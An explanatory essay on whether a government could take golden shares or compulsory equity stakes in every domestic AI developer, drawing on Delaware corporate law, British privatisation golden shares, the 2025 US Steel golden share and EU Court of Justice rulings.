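# Golden shares and compulsory equity stakes: could a government become part-owner of every domestic AI developer?

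## Why would a government want a stake in every AI developer?

A government can own part of a private company by holding shares in it, as any investor can. Governments have bought shares to rescue failing firms, kept some when privatizing industries, and held them in national funds that invest for the public. In 2026, American politicians on both the left and right proposed that the United States own part of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability.

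Supporters of public ownership want ordinary people to share in the profits from AI and to have some say in how developers behave. But a government with shares in two developers has no owner's rights over their competitors. It could try to fix that by taking a golden share, or a block of ordinary shares, in every domestic developer. Whether that would help depends largely on what rights the shares carry.

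### What a share gives its owner

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its owner normally gets a claim on the company's profit, a vote, and a limited right to information. The owner receives part of that profit only if the company's board of directors declares a dividend, and otherwise gains only if the shares rise in value.

Votes matter mostly because they decide who sits on the board. Most large American companies register in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* the board manages a company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The board picks the chief executive, who hires the staff. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, with one vote per share by default. They also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter. The company doesn't need their approval to release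 a new AI model, so a shareholder who wants to influence that decision has to work through the directors.

Under the default rule in the Delaware Code, an ordinary resolution passes if a majority of the shares at the meeting are voted for it. An owner with exactly half of the votes can therefore block any ordinary resolution, but can't pass one if all the other owners vote against it.

A shareholder's right to information is narrow too. A Delaware shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect a set list of records, including board minutes, papers that went to the board and three years of annual accounts. Safety test results are on that list only if someone gave them to the board. To get other specific records, the shareholder must show a court a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. A director can inspect corporate records much more freely,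 for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A government that wants to know what a model did in testing may therefore learn more from one board seat than from a large block of shares.

The charter, the company's founding document, can change almost all of this. In particular, it can divide the shares into classes, each with its own votes and financial rights, which may differ from those of other classes. The Delaware Code permits classes with full, limited or no voting rights, and the charter can let one class elect its own directors. Founders like this because they can sell shares to the public and keep the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

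Anthropic is an extreme case. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public, provides for five classes:

- Class A shares, the ones on sale, have one vote each.
- Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, bring the same income and no votes except where the law requires them.
- Class E shares, for employees, carry votes on a few limited matters and no income.
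- Class F is a single share for the co-founders, with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no income.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It elects a majority of the board and also brings no income.

A government that took half of the Class A and Class N shares would collect half of any dividends but have about a quarter of the general vote, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. So owning half of one developer can give a government quite different rights from owning half of another.

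### Three kinds of public stake

A golden share is a special share, often a single one with little or no financial value, that lets its holder veto listed company decisions or appoint a director. The name dates from the 1980s, when the British government kept such shares in companies it was selling to private investors. The veto is usually a consent right, meaning that a listed decision needs the holder's approval. Anthropic's Class T share is a similar private arrangement, since it also gives power without money. But according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its holder receives notice of certain major actions, which is less than a veto. A golden share can block listed decisions but can't make the company do anything, so a government with a veto over the sale of a developer could not use it to order a safety test.

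In a negotiated stake, a company agrees to give or sell shares to the state in return for money, permission or favour. Government rescues often work this way. Patterson and Mallaby note in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that the US government ended up with about 60 percent of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis and sold its last shares around 2013. The government also got its stake in the chipmaker Intel through a deal, and OpenAI has offered the government a 5 percent stake.

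A compulsory stake is a set of ordinary shares that a company must by law give the state, whether or not the state pays for them. The main current example is Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a tax.

| | Votes | Vetoes | Income | Who must consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden share | Few or none on ordinary matters; sometimes a right to appoint a director | Over the listed decisions | Little or none | The board and usually the shareholders, unless a law imposes the share |
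| Negotiated stake | In proportion to the shares, unless the deal restricts them | Only if the deal adds them | In proportion to the shares | The board; also the shareholders if the charter has to change |
| Compulsory stake | Whatever the law attaches to the shares | None as such, though half the votes can block a shareholder resolution | In proportion to the shares | The legislature; the company has no choice |

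The categories overlap a little. The US government got its golden share in US Steel by bargaining over its approval of a merger.

The last column determines how hard each stake is to get. Adding a new share class to an existing Delaware company normally means changing the charter, unless the charter already lets the board define new classes. Under the Delaware Code, the board must propose the change and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, with a separate vote for any class whose rights would suffer. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share would decide the general vote by itself. Issuing more ordinary shares is simpler. If the charter authorises enough of them, the board can issue them for cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation", and a court will accept the directors' valuation of that benefit unless there was fraud. A willing board therefore has plenty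 of room to give the state shares in exchange for goodwill. If the board refused, the government would need a law to get them.

### The coverage gap

The coverage gap is the set of developers in which the government holds no stake and so has no owner's rights.

Suppose there are five rival developers of equal size, called Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak, and the state owns half of Ash and half of Birch. Each earns $5 billion a month, which is about the right scale, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. All five have just finished a new model that should bring in another $1 billion a month. Testers at Ash and Birch find that their models give dangerous help to people breaking into computer networks. The state's directors persuade both boards to wait three months while engineers fix the problem. Half the shares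 might not be enough to achieve this, but the example assumes they are. The models at Cedar, Elm and Oak have the same flaw, and their boards release them at once.

Ash and Birch each lose the $3 billion that the new model would have earned in those months. Suppose also that a tenth of their existing business moves to competitors with newer products, which costs each of them another $1.5 billion. Each has then lost $4.5 billion, or nearly a month's revenue, and the state, as half-owner, loses half of any profit that revenue would have brought. Cedar, Elm and Oak each take in $3 billion from their own new models and $1 billion from customers who left Ash and Birch, money they can spend on chips, staff and the next model. Some of those customers will not return when Ash and Birch release their models.

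The delay gave the public almost no protection against misuse, because anyone who wants help breaking into a network can rent Cedar's model. It gave some protection against accidents. If each flawed release has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident within the three months, and the chances are independent, then the chance of at least one accident is 9.6 percent with five releases and 5.9 percent with three. Even these figures overstate the benefit of the delay, because the customers who switched are now using models that nobody has fixed.

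The example assumes that the five developers are equally advanced. If Ash and Birch were a year ahead, they would lose some sales by waiting three months, but their customers would have nothing better to switch to and the danger would stay off the market. A state that owned part of the clear leaders could tolerate gaps in its ownership for a while. But that is hard to rely on in AI, where the lead has changed often.

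Developers seem to reason in roughly this way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers do not, but that any slowdown in development has to be industry-wide. The same post connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models had fallen behind in practical quality. This evidence is only suggestive, because revenue still rose 45 percent in three months and Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including the season. It is plausible that falling behind hurts a developer's revenue, but the one-tenth in the example is a guess.

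### Sharing the income and governing the conduct

People who want public stakes in AI companies usually want the public to have both control over the companies and a share of their gains. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, separate these aims in Senator Bernie Sanders’ case for his bill, in which voting shares and board seats would give the public control and the stock would return part of the gains. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, makes the same distinction by asking which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen oversight.

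Lacking a stake in some developers does limited harm if the state's aim is income. If the five developers make equal profits, a state that owns half of Ash and half of Birch is entitled to a fifth of the industry's profit, compared with half if it owned half of all five. It gets less money, but each dollar from Ash is worth the same whatever Cedar does. It can also make up the difference in other ways, for example by taxing Cedar or buying its shares on the stock market.

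The effects of companies' conduct don't add up the way income does. If Ash holds a model back, both the benefit and what Ash loses depend on whether Cedar does the same. A gap in the state's holdings can also reduce the state's income, but mainly when it uses its votes to restrain the companies it owns and their competitors take the business. The effect would be small if the state only collected dividends.

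That gives a part-owner a reason not to restrain the company. Sanders and Schneier argue that public ownership ties the government's finances to the companies' valuations, so officials will want to remove regulation and increase sales as eagerly as any private investor. In their view, the oil holdings of Norway's national fund have made the government more timid about the climate without making oil companies greener. Their opinion article is not strong evidence, because it doesn't measure the effect, but the incentive is real, since the state in the example pays half the cost of its own caution. They propose pursuing the aims separately, with taxes to raise money and publicly built AI models to put competitive pressure on the companies' behaviour.

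Stakes in all five developers would take away Cedar's opportunity, at least among domestic companies. They would also put one owner's directors on the boards of five competitors. The American Action Forum's *AI*, a policy paper against public stakes, makes this a main objection. It argues that government directors would have reason to manage the whole industry rather than help one company compete, and notes that US law already bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing firms. This is a fair worry about prices and innovation. But coordination among competitors would help with a safety delay, and the owner of Ash and Birch lacked it.

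### From idea to politics in 2026

OpenAI proposed a national public wealth fund in April 2026, and Senator Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that on 5 June David Sacks, President Donald Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea of nationalising AI, and that hours later Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. A few weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the administration a stake, and he has suggested that other AI companies do the same. By 19 November the federal government held stakes in 40 companies of all kinds, according to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

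### Three tests for a public stake

Any plan to close the coverage gap with shares has to pass three tests.

A government could negotiate for a stake in every AI developer, but each developer would have to agree, and those most likely to refuse may well be the ones whose conduct the government most wants to change. A compulsory stake would require the legislature to pass a law and the courts not to strike it down.

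A government that only wants income can get it from stakes in most developers. If it wants to influence how developers behave, it may need a stake in all of them, because a single capable developer outside the scheme can be enough to put the others back in the position of Ash and Birch.

Owning shares in every AI developer would not necessarily give a government influence over their safety decisions. The shares might carry no votes, the government might have promised not to vote, or it might be able to veto the sale of a company but not the release of a model. Evidence that a stake changes conduct would be a safety decision that came out differently because the state was an owner.

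## What have golden shares in Britain and in US Steel allowed governments to do?

Britain still holds several of the golden shares it created during the privatisations of the 1980s. The United States got its first in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The British record covers about four decades and dozens of companies, compared with about eighteen months and one company in the United States.

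### How ministers wrote a veto into the articles

Rolls-Royce makes aircraft engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. The government nationalised it in 1971 and sold it to the public in 1987. Before the sale the state owned the whole company, so ministers could put whatever they liked into its articles of association, which are similar to an American company's charter. They created one extra share with a face value of £1, officially called a special share, and kept it for the government when they sold the ordinary shares. The articles listed rules that nobody could change without the written consent of the special share's holder.

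Under British company law, as in Delaware, a company normally can't alter the rights of one class of shares without that class's consent. The articles treated any change to a listed rule as a change to the rights of the golden share. As the only member of that share's class, the government could block such a change even if holders of 99 percent of the ordinary shares voted for it. The golden share carried no vote at ordinary company meetings and no dividend.

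The rules varied from company to company. The common ones were:

- a cap on how much of the company any one investor could hold, usually 15 percent of the votes
- a cap on foreign ownership, either for each foreign investor or for all of them together
- a need for the government's consent before the company sold a large part of its business
- a requirement that the chief executive or a majority of the directors be British.

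The directors could enforce an ownership cap by suspending an investor's votes and making that investor sell the excess.

None of this took anything from a private owner. People who bought shares in Rolls-Royce in 1987 could read the company's articles first and decide what to pay. Shares in a company that nobody can take over are probably worth a little less, because their owners can't hope for a bidder to pay a premium. If so, the government bore that cost as the seller, by receiving a lower price.

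### What happened when bidders arrived

Britoil was a North Sea oil company that the government sold in two stages, in 1982 and 1985. The government kept an unusually strong golden share, which let it outvote all the other shareholders combined if anyone tried to take control of the company. In December 1987 BP bought a large block of Britoil's shares and then bid for the rest. The Treasury warned that it would use the golden share to keep BP from controlling the board. Most of Britoil's shareholders sold to BP anyway, in a deal worth about £2.5 billion, so BP owned a company that it might not be allowed to run. In February 1988 the government dropped its objection in return for assurances from BP about Britoil's spending and its base in Glasgow.

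So the golden share didn't keep Britoil independent, but ministers used it as leverage to get promises they would have had more trouble getting without it.

When the government sold the carmaker Jaguar in 1984, it kept a golden share that capped any one holding at 15 percent until the end of 1990. In the autumn of 1989 Ford began buying Jaguar shares while Jaguar's managers, who had reason to expect another year of protection, were negotiating with General Motors about a smaller partnership. On 31 October the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that the government would give up its veto early if Jaguar's shareholders voted to lift the cap. The company could not make him use the veto, and two days later its board accepted an offer from Ford of about £1.6 billion.

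Ministers were sometimes willing to block takeovers. In 1996 Ian Lang, then trade secretary, said the government would use its golden shares in the two big electricity generators, National Power and PowerGen, to stop takeovers. Southern Company, an American utility that had been interested in National Power, then gave up the idea of taking it over.

Britain has since redeemed many of its golden shares, including the one in the airport company BAA, which the EU's top court ruled against in 2003. The best-known remaining ones are in defence. In *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, a client briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) give Britain's share in BAE Systems as a typical case of a government keeping some control over a strategic company. BAE makes warships, submarines and combat aircraft. No foreign investor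 may hold more than 15 percent of its votes, and its chief executive must be a British citizen. Rolls-Royce also has a 15 percent cap on each foreign holding, and rules on the sale of major assets and the nationality of directors.

In 2012 BAE tried to merge with EADS, the European company that owned Airbus. The defence secretary, Philip Hammond, said on television that the government would use its golden share to veto the merger if the companies didn't meet its conditions. The companies abandoned the deal a few days later, mostly because the German government opposed it, so the British government didn't need to use its veto.

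These shares give the government very little say in the companies' day-to-day business. When the pandemic grounded airlines in 2020, Rolls-Royce announced that it would cut at least 9,000 jobs. The government could have blocked a foreign takeover of Rolls-Royce that year, but it had no say in the job cuts because its golden share didn't cover them.

### A whole sector for a fixed term

Counting vetoes is a poor way to measure how much the British shares achieved, because an ownership cap can deter bidders before they make an offer. The best evidence comes from two industries in which the government held time-limited golden shares in every company it sold.

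The government sold the ten regional water and sewerage companies of England and Wales in December 1989, with golden shares and 15 percent caps due to last until the end of 1994. A year later it sold the twelve regional electricity companies on similar terms, with protection until 31 March 1995. These protections were meant to give new managers about five years to get used to private ownership before anyone could take over the companies.

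Nobody took over any of the twenty-two companies while the caps were in force. In December 1994 the conglomerate Trafalgar House bid for Northern Electric, assuming that the cap would soon be gone. That bid failed, but takeovers came quickly once the caps ended. In the second half of 1995, Southern Company bought South Western Electricity, Hanson bought Eastern Electricity, ScottishPower bought Manweb, and North West Water bought its local electricity company, Norweb. By the middle of 1997, eleven of the twelve electricity companies had new owners, seven of them American utilities. Among the water companies, the French group Lyonnaise des Eaux bought Northumbrian Water and ScottishPower bought Southern Water.

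This is fairly strong evidence that the caps worked. Rising profits and a booming market for utilities must explain some of the bids, but they don't explain why the bids started when they did.

Even in the water industry, golden shares did not cover every company. About a quarter of people in England and Wales got their tap water from smaller companies that had always been private. Ministers could create golden shares only in companies the state had owned, so these smaller companies had none. French water groups bought many of them around the time of the privatisation.

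After the shares expired, the government could still block takeovers. In 1996 it used ordinary merger law to stop National Power and PowerGen from buying two of the electricity companies, and to stop two water companies from buying South West Water. For years the government had held a golden share in every company in an industry, but it never relied on those shares to control what customers paid or how clean the water was. Parliament left the companies' conduct to regulators, who set price limits and enforced the companies' licences.

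### How Washington got its share in US Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for $55 a share. That was 40 percent above the market price and nearly 60 percent above an earlier offer from an American competitor, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that defends the golden share. US Steel's shareholders approved the sale by a large majority in April 2024.

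Nippon Steel and US Steel still needed the government's permission for the takeover. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. If the agencies can't agree, the president decides. President Joe Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. Trump, who had also promised to block it, ordered a new review in April. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that the danger of a permanent ban made Nippon improve its offer by promising more investment and adding the golden share.

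Trump approved the takeover on 13 June 2025 in a White House executive order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*. The order kept Biden's finding that Nippon might threaten national security. It also kept his ban, but added an exception that allows the takeover if the companies sign a national security agreement with the government "and remain in compliance thereafter". If they break the agreement, even after the deal has closed, they lose the exception that makes the takeover legal.

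The order doesn't mention a golden share. The share's terms are in the agreement, which is secret, and in US Steel's public charter. The companies also summarised the agreement in a press release. According to Friedman and colleagues, US Steel must stay an American company with its headquarters in Pittsburgh, have US citizens as its main managers and most of its directors, and keep enough American capacity to meet demand. A security committee of three independent directors monitors compliance and reports to the government as well as to the board. Nippon also promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028.

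### What needs the president's consent

The charter from June 2025 lists ten kinds of decision that US Steel can't take without written consent. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, reprints the list in full. The table splits the restriction on plants into two rows, because the dates differ.

| What US Steel can't do without consent | Until when |
| --- | --- |
| Change its charter, apart from changes that the security agreement provides for | No end date |
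| Change its name, leave its Pittsburgh headquarters or move its legal home out of the US | No end date |
| Reduce, waive or delay the scheduled investments | No end date, but the schedule covers 2025 to 2028 |
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant | 18 June 2027 |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Ignore the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
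| Make a sizeable purchase of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers | No end date |
| Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85 percent of a market index | No end date |
| Take direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date |
| Cut employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Make large changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the US | No end date |

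Any listed act that the company takes without consent is legally void. This remedy works well against acts such as a merger or a change of name, which a court can treat as never having happened. It is less useful if the company lets a furnace go cold, because someone still has to pay to reheat it.

Several of the restrictions are looser than they look. The plant clause doesn't apply to temporary idling or to events outside the company's control. The sourcing clause exempts changes that the company intends to benefit itself or its customers, which would cover most changes it would want to make. The clause on salaries only stops the company from cutting them, although Techdirt includes executive pay among the decisions that Trump can veto.

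The price clause is the most intrusive as written. If the index averaged $865 a ton, about the market price in late June 2025, US Steel would need consent to sell below an average of about $735. Ali Oktay, a steel analyst at S&P Global, expected little effect because the company sells much of its steel at fixed prices or at prices already tied to an index (S&P Global 2025). A government may also use its veto to help people other than customers, since a price floor mainly protects US Steel's competitors from being undercut by a company with a rich new parent.

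### Who holds the powers

The charter names Donald Trump. While he is president, he or someone he designates must give the consent. Under any other president, it must come from the CFIUS monitoring agencies, which are the departments of the Treasury and Commerce.

Techdirt argues that this makes the arrangement a personal grant of power to a politician, not a golden share. Lawyers who have worked on CFIUS cases see less of a difference. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the president's direct role was unique, but that the agencies report to the president anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same point and regards the golden share as an ordinary CFIUS agreement with a more impressive name. There is much truth in this, since CFIUS has often made companies keep operations in the country or accept a government-approved director. The new parts were the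 share itself and the promise to invest, which David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global he had never seen in such an agreement.

The share pays no dividend and carries no vote on ordinary matters, and the government can't sell it. Besides the consent rights, it lets the government appoint and remove one director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*, Trump (2025) used that right on 20 November 2025 to appoint David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. He also wrote that he held the share, and he chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights on his behalf. Both men keep their roles only while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. Friedman and colleagues describe the government's appointee as an independent director, but Shapiro works for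 the government, so he can be independent only of US Steel and Nippon.

One director can't win a vote alone, but Shapiro has a director's wider access to the company's records and can tell the other directors what the government is likely to refuse before they vote on it.

Nippon also got some protection. S&P Global found that the charter bars several people from ever being Trump's designee, including anyone acting for Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace US Steel's chief executive earlier in 2025. According to The Daily Upside, Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, but officials insisted on making them permanent. The dates in the table suggest a compromise in which the share is permanent but some of its most valuable powers expire.

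### Granite City

US Steel's Granite City plant in Illinois once made both iron and steel. The company stopped making iron there in 2023 but continued other work. In September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, it planned to shut down the remaining operations, where about 800 people worked.

Paoli (2025) reports that Trump used the golden share to halt the shutdown, a story that *The Wall Street Journal* broke. The *Harvard Law Review* note calls this an exercise of the veto, but press accounts describe a phone call in which the government warned that it would use its powers if US Steel went ahead. They also report that the company meant to keep the 800 workers on its payroll, whereas the note says they were soon to lose their jobs. In either case, the company backed down and kept the plant running.

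US Steel changed a decision because the government had a veto over it, whereas most of the British cases concerned who owned a company rather than what it did. The equivalent in AI would be a developer changing a safety decision because a government could veto it.

But the golden share may not fully explain the government's influence over the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) describes the White House as relying on Nippon's commitment to keep production going and on the terms of the security agreement. CFIUS could have banned plant closures in an ordinary agreement, without a share. The government could also hurt or help the company in other ways, including through the tariffs that protect it from foreign steel, so the company would hesitate to defy the president even if he had no veto.

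It is still unclear how well the government could enforce its rights if they were contested. According to the *Harvard Law Review* note, they are enforceable and unlikely to fall in court. The note also cites Bauerle Danzman, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, who thinks the government's options for enforcement are fairly weak. Threatening to undo a finished takeover is less useful than it sounds, because doing so would be a drastic response to a dispute over one plant. The Granite City dispute didn't settle whether the rights are enforceable, because US Steel gave way before the case went to court.

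The veto's role in later events at the plant is less clear. In December 2025 US Steel decided to restart the blast furnace it had idled two years before. The Congressional Research Service notes that Nippon hadn't publicly considered this investment at the time of the takeover. The veto may have encouraged the restart, since a company that has to keep a plant open has more reason to make it useful. But the government had also raised steel tariffs in 2025 to get American mills to run at 80 percent of capacity or more, and the tariffs alone could have made the furnace worth restarting. The veto over closing Granite City runs out in June 2027. If the plant is still busy a year or two after that, the market was probably the main reason for the restart.

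In 2026 the golden share became an issue in contract talks between US Steel and the United Steelworkers union. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article from September, describes the security agreement as a complication for both US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, which was negotiating with the same union. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, thinks the share put Trump in a difficult position. That is plausible because a president who says publicly that he controls a company can't easily tell its workers that their pay is a private matter, and the charter lets him veto cuts to base salaries but not order a raise. Neither the government nor the company seems to have announced any formal refusal of consent in 2026.

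### Why a veto doesn't produce investment

The most valuable thing the government got out of the deal was Nippon's promise to invest about $11 billion, which came from the bargaining over the takeover rather than from the golden share. In August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, Nippon was offering to invest at least $1 billion in US Steel's mill in Pennsylvania and about $300 million in the one in Gary, Indiana. After Biden's ban and Trump's new review, the promise had grown to about $11 billion across the company, and the charter contains a schedule of $10.8 billion between 2025 and 2028. Friedman and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether Nippon offered the money or the government asked for it.

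The golden share lets the government insist on spending that US Steel has already agreed to, because the company needs the government's consent to reduce, waive or delay any investment on the schedule. Without a schedule, this power would have no effect. Once the company has spent the scheduled money, the government can't use the share to demand another $11 billion.

Burritt (2026), US Steel's chief executive, told Congress about a new hot strip mill in Pennsylvania, a major furnace repair at Gary and an expansion in Arkansas. So at least some of the promised work is under way. But the company has its own reasons to modernise its mills, and Nippon presumably wants to protect the more than $14 billion it paid for US Steel.

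If the government had only the veto on closing plants, it could keep an old mill open, but the company could run it with as few staff and as little maintenance as the law allowed. US Steel's coking plant in Pennsylvania shows how bad the condition of a working plant can get. County officials recorded 167 uncontrolled releases of air pollution from it in 2024.

A veto over closures can make it harder for a government to get the investment it wants, because a company that can't close old plants has to keep spending money on them. Repairing the Gary furnace will cost about $300 million and keep it running for another 15 to 20 years. The Congressional Research Service explains that money spent on old furnaces can't go into newer ways of making iron, and that a newly repaired furnace gives the company a reason to delay replacing it. The government may well be happy with that trade-off, since the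 older mills employ more people.

A veto can be drafted so that it works as an order. One of the ten clauses requires consent if US Steel wants to ignore the agencies' recommendations on trade cases, such as complaints against cheap imports, which in effect lets officials tell the company what to do. Lawyers could write similar clauses for other subjects, including the safety of AI models, as long as they can specify in advance what action they want and how to tell whether the company has taken it. That is easy enough with a trade complaint or a sum of money, but much harder with effort, because a company can spend exactly what it promised on a new mill or a safety team and still do the work badly.

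### Nobody had to force an unwilling company

Britain and the United States got their golden shares in different ways, but neither had to impose one on an unwilling independent company.

The British government owned the companies, so it could write the rules before selling shares to anyone else. The US government didn't own US Steel, but it could block the sale to Nippon, which both companies badly wanted. US Steel's shareholders would get $55 a share only if the deal closed. Nippon then owned the whole company, so no other shareholders remained to object to the new restrictions. Nippon could also have abandoned the deal. The *Harvard Law Review* note uses this point to defend golden shares against the charge that they are an abuse of power, since the government can get one through a security agreement only if the company agrees.

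For the same reason, golden shares are much less useful for closing the coverage gap in AI. The government doesn't own the leading American AI developers, so it can't keep a golden share when selling them. Most of them aren't seeking a foreign buyer either, so CFIUS has no takeover it could approve in exchange for a golden share. At Anthropic, the founders alone could vote down a new class of shares for the government.

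CFIUS can also review some smaller foreign investments in American companies that work with sensitive technology. AI developers need a great deal of money, and one that wanted tens of billions of dollars from a foreign government's fund might agree to give the US government a golden share in return for approval. But a developer that objected could avoid the review by raising the money from Americans instead.

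## Why did the EU's top court strike down most golden shares?

Between 2002 and 2007 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against golden shares or similar powers in Portugal, France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. Belgium was the only country to win such a case in those years. Most of the losing governments had let ministers block mergers, sales or purchases of shares for almost any reason. Belgium's minister could object only to a few kinds of decision, had to act within weeks, and had to give reasons that a court could check.

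These rulings bind EU member states. They don't bind the United States, so they don't affect whether the US Steel share is lawful, and they no longer bind Britain, which left the EU in 2020. They are still useful to anyone designing a golden share, because the judges had to work out what makes a state veto acceptable.

### Why a veto restricts the movement of capital

Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, called Article 73b or Article 56 in older judgments, bans restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between them and the rest of the world. Buying shares is a movement of capital. The court distinguishes direct investment, in which the buyer gets enough shares to take an effective part in running the company, from portfolio investment, in which the buyer only wants a financial return.

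In *Commission v France* (2002), the Court of Justice held that Article 63 bans more than discrimination. A rule that is likely to deter investors in other member states from buying a company's shares also breaches the article, unless the government can justify the rule. A golden share can therefore be unlawful even though it doesn't stop anyone from sending money across a border. Most golden shares also treat all nationalities alike, but the court rejected that defence when France relied on it.

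The Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006) gives the fullest account of how a veto deters investors. Someone who buys 30 percent of a company normally expects a matching influence over it. If the government can block a merger with a single share, it has more influence than it paid for and the investor has less.

The argument about portfolio investors is that a refusal could lower the share price. Suppose a company's shares trade at €100 and a merger would raise them to €130. If investors see a one-in-three chance that a minister will block it, their expected gain falls from €30 a share to €20.

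The court's reasoning about portfolio investors is weaker than its reasoning about direct investors. A portfolio investor who knows about the veto can pay less for the shares and may do as well as before. A lower price doesn't solve the problem for a company that wants control, because the minister may still use the veto. The Dutch government argued that its golden shares had not discouraged anyone and that any effect was too uncertain to matter. The court found it enough that the government might one day block a decision that was in the company's interest, and didn't ask for evidence of lost investment.

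### The court's test

A restriction can still be lawful if the government has a good enough reason for it. The judgments set out five requirements:

1. The veto must serve a legitimate public interest, such as public security or the supply of an essential service.
2. It must be suited to protecting that interest.
3. It must go no further than necessary. If companies have to get approval in advance, the court asks whether it would be enough for them to report what they have done afterwards.
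4. The grounds for refusal must be objective and free of discrimination, and companies must be able to know them in advance.
5. Anyone affected must be able to challenge a refusal in court.

To rely on public security, a government must show "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society", and it can't be the only judge of whether such a threat exists.

The last two requirements depend on each other. If the law says only that a minister may refuse consent in the national interest, a judge has almost no standard for reviewing the refusal, so a right to sue offers little protection.

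When a government fails the test, the court declares that the government has broken the treaty, but doesn't cancel the golden share itself. The government must then change its rules. If it doesn't, the European Commission, which brings most of these cases, can go back to the court and ask for fines.

### Portugal and France lose

The same eleven judges decided the cases against Portugal, France and Belgium on 4 June 2002.

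Portugal was selling companies it had nationalised in the 1970s. Fifteen decrees capped foreign ownership of various banks, insurers, and energy and transport companies at between 5 and 40 percent. Anyone, Portuguese or foreign, needed the finance minister's permission to hold more than 10 percent of the votes in a company covered by the privatisation law.

Portugal more or less conceded that its caps on foreign investors broke the treaty, but said it had promised not to use them. In *Commission of the European Communities v Portuguese Republic* (2002), the Court of Justice held that this wasn't enough, because officials can change a practice whenever they like and investors would remain unsure of their rights. Portugal defended the minister's approval power as a way to choose strategic partners, strengthen competition and modernise industry. The court replied that economic grounds can never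 justify such a restriction, so Portugal failed the first requirement.

France had a better reason for the golden share it created in 1993 by converting one of its ordinary shares in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. An investor needed the economy minister's approval to go above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company's capital or votes. The minister could also oppose the sale of a majority holding in any of four subsidiaries, including those in Gabon and Congo, or the use of such a holding as security for a loan.

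The French government said that in a crisis it might have to requisition Elf's crude oil abroad, which it could do only if the company's headquarters stayed in France. The court agreed that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim. But the only limit on the minister's approval power was a general reference to the national interest, and investors could not tell what would lead to a refusal. A minister could have used the power to keep out a buyer who posed no threat to the oil supply. The court ruled against both powers.

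### Why Belgium won

Belgium's golden shares were in SNTC, which owned fuel pipelines, and Distrigaz, which owned gas pipelines and storage. As in France, the government wanted to keep energy flowing in a crisis. The main difference was the procedure.

If Distrigaz wanted to sell a gas storage site, it had to notify the energy minister, who then had 21 days to oppose the sale on the ground that it would harm the national interest in energy. The company didn't need approval, so the sale could stand if the minister did nothing.

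The minister could also appoint two non-voting representatives to each company's board. If they thought a board decision contrary to national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, but it became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days. If the representatives had been properly invited to the meeting, the company would therefore know within twelve working days whether the decision was final.

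In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted Belgium's golden-share powers for several reasons. The companies could make their own decisions unless the minister stepped in within strict deadlines. The powers covered strategic assets and management decisions about them, and the minister could act only if a decision threatened energy policy goals. The minister also had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

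France's power over the four Elf subsidiaries was also a right to oppose decisions rather than a requirement for approval. France lost on that power too, because nothing limited the minister's discretion, so the timing alone didn't decide the case.

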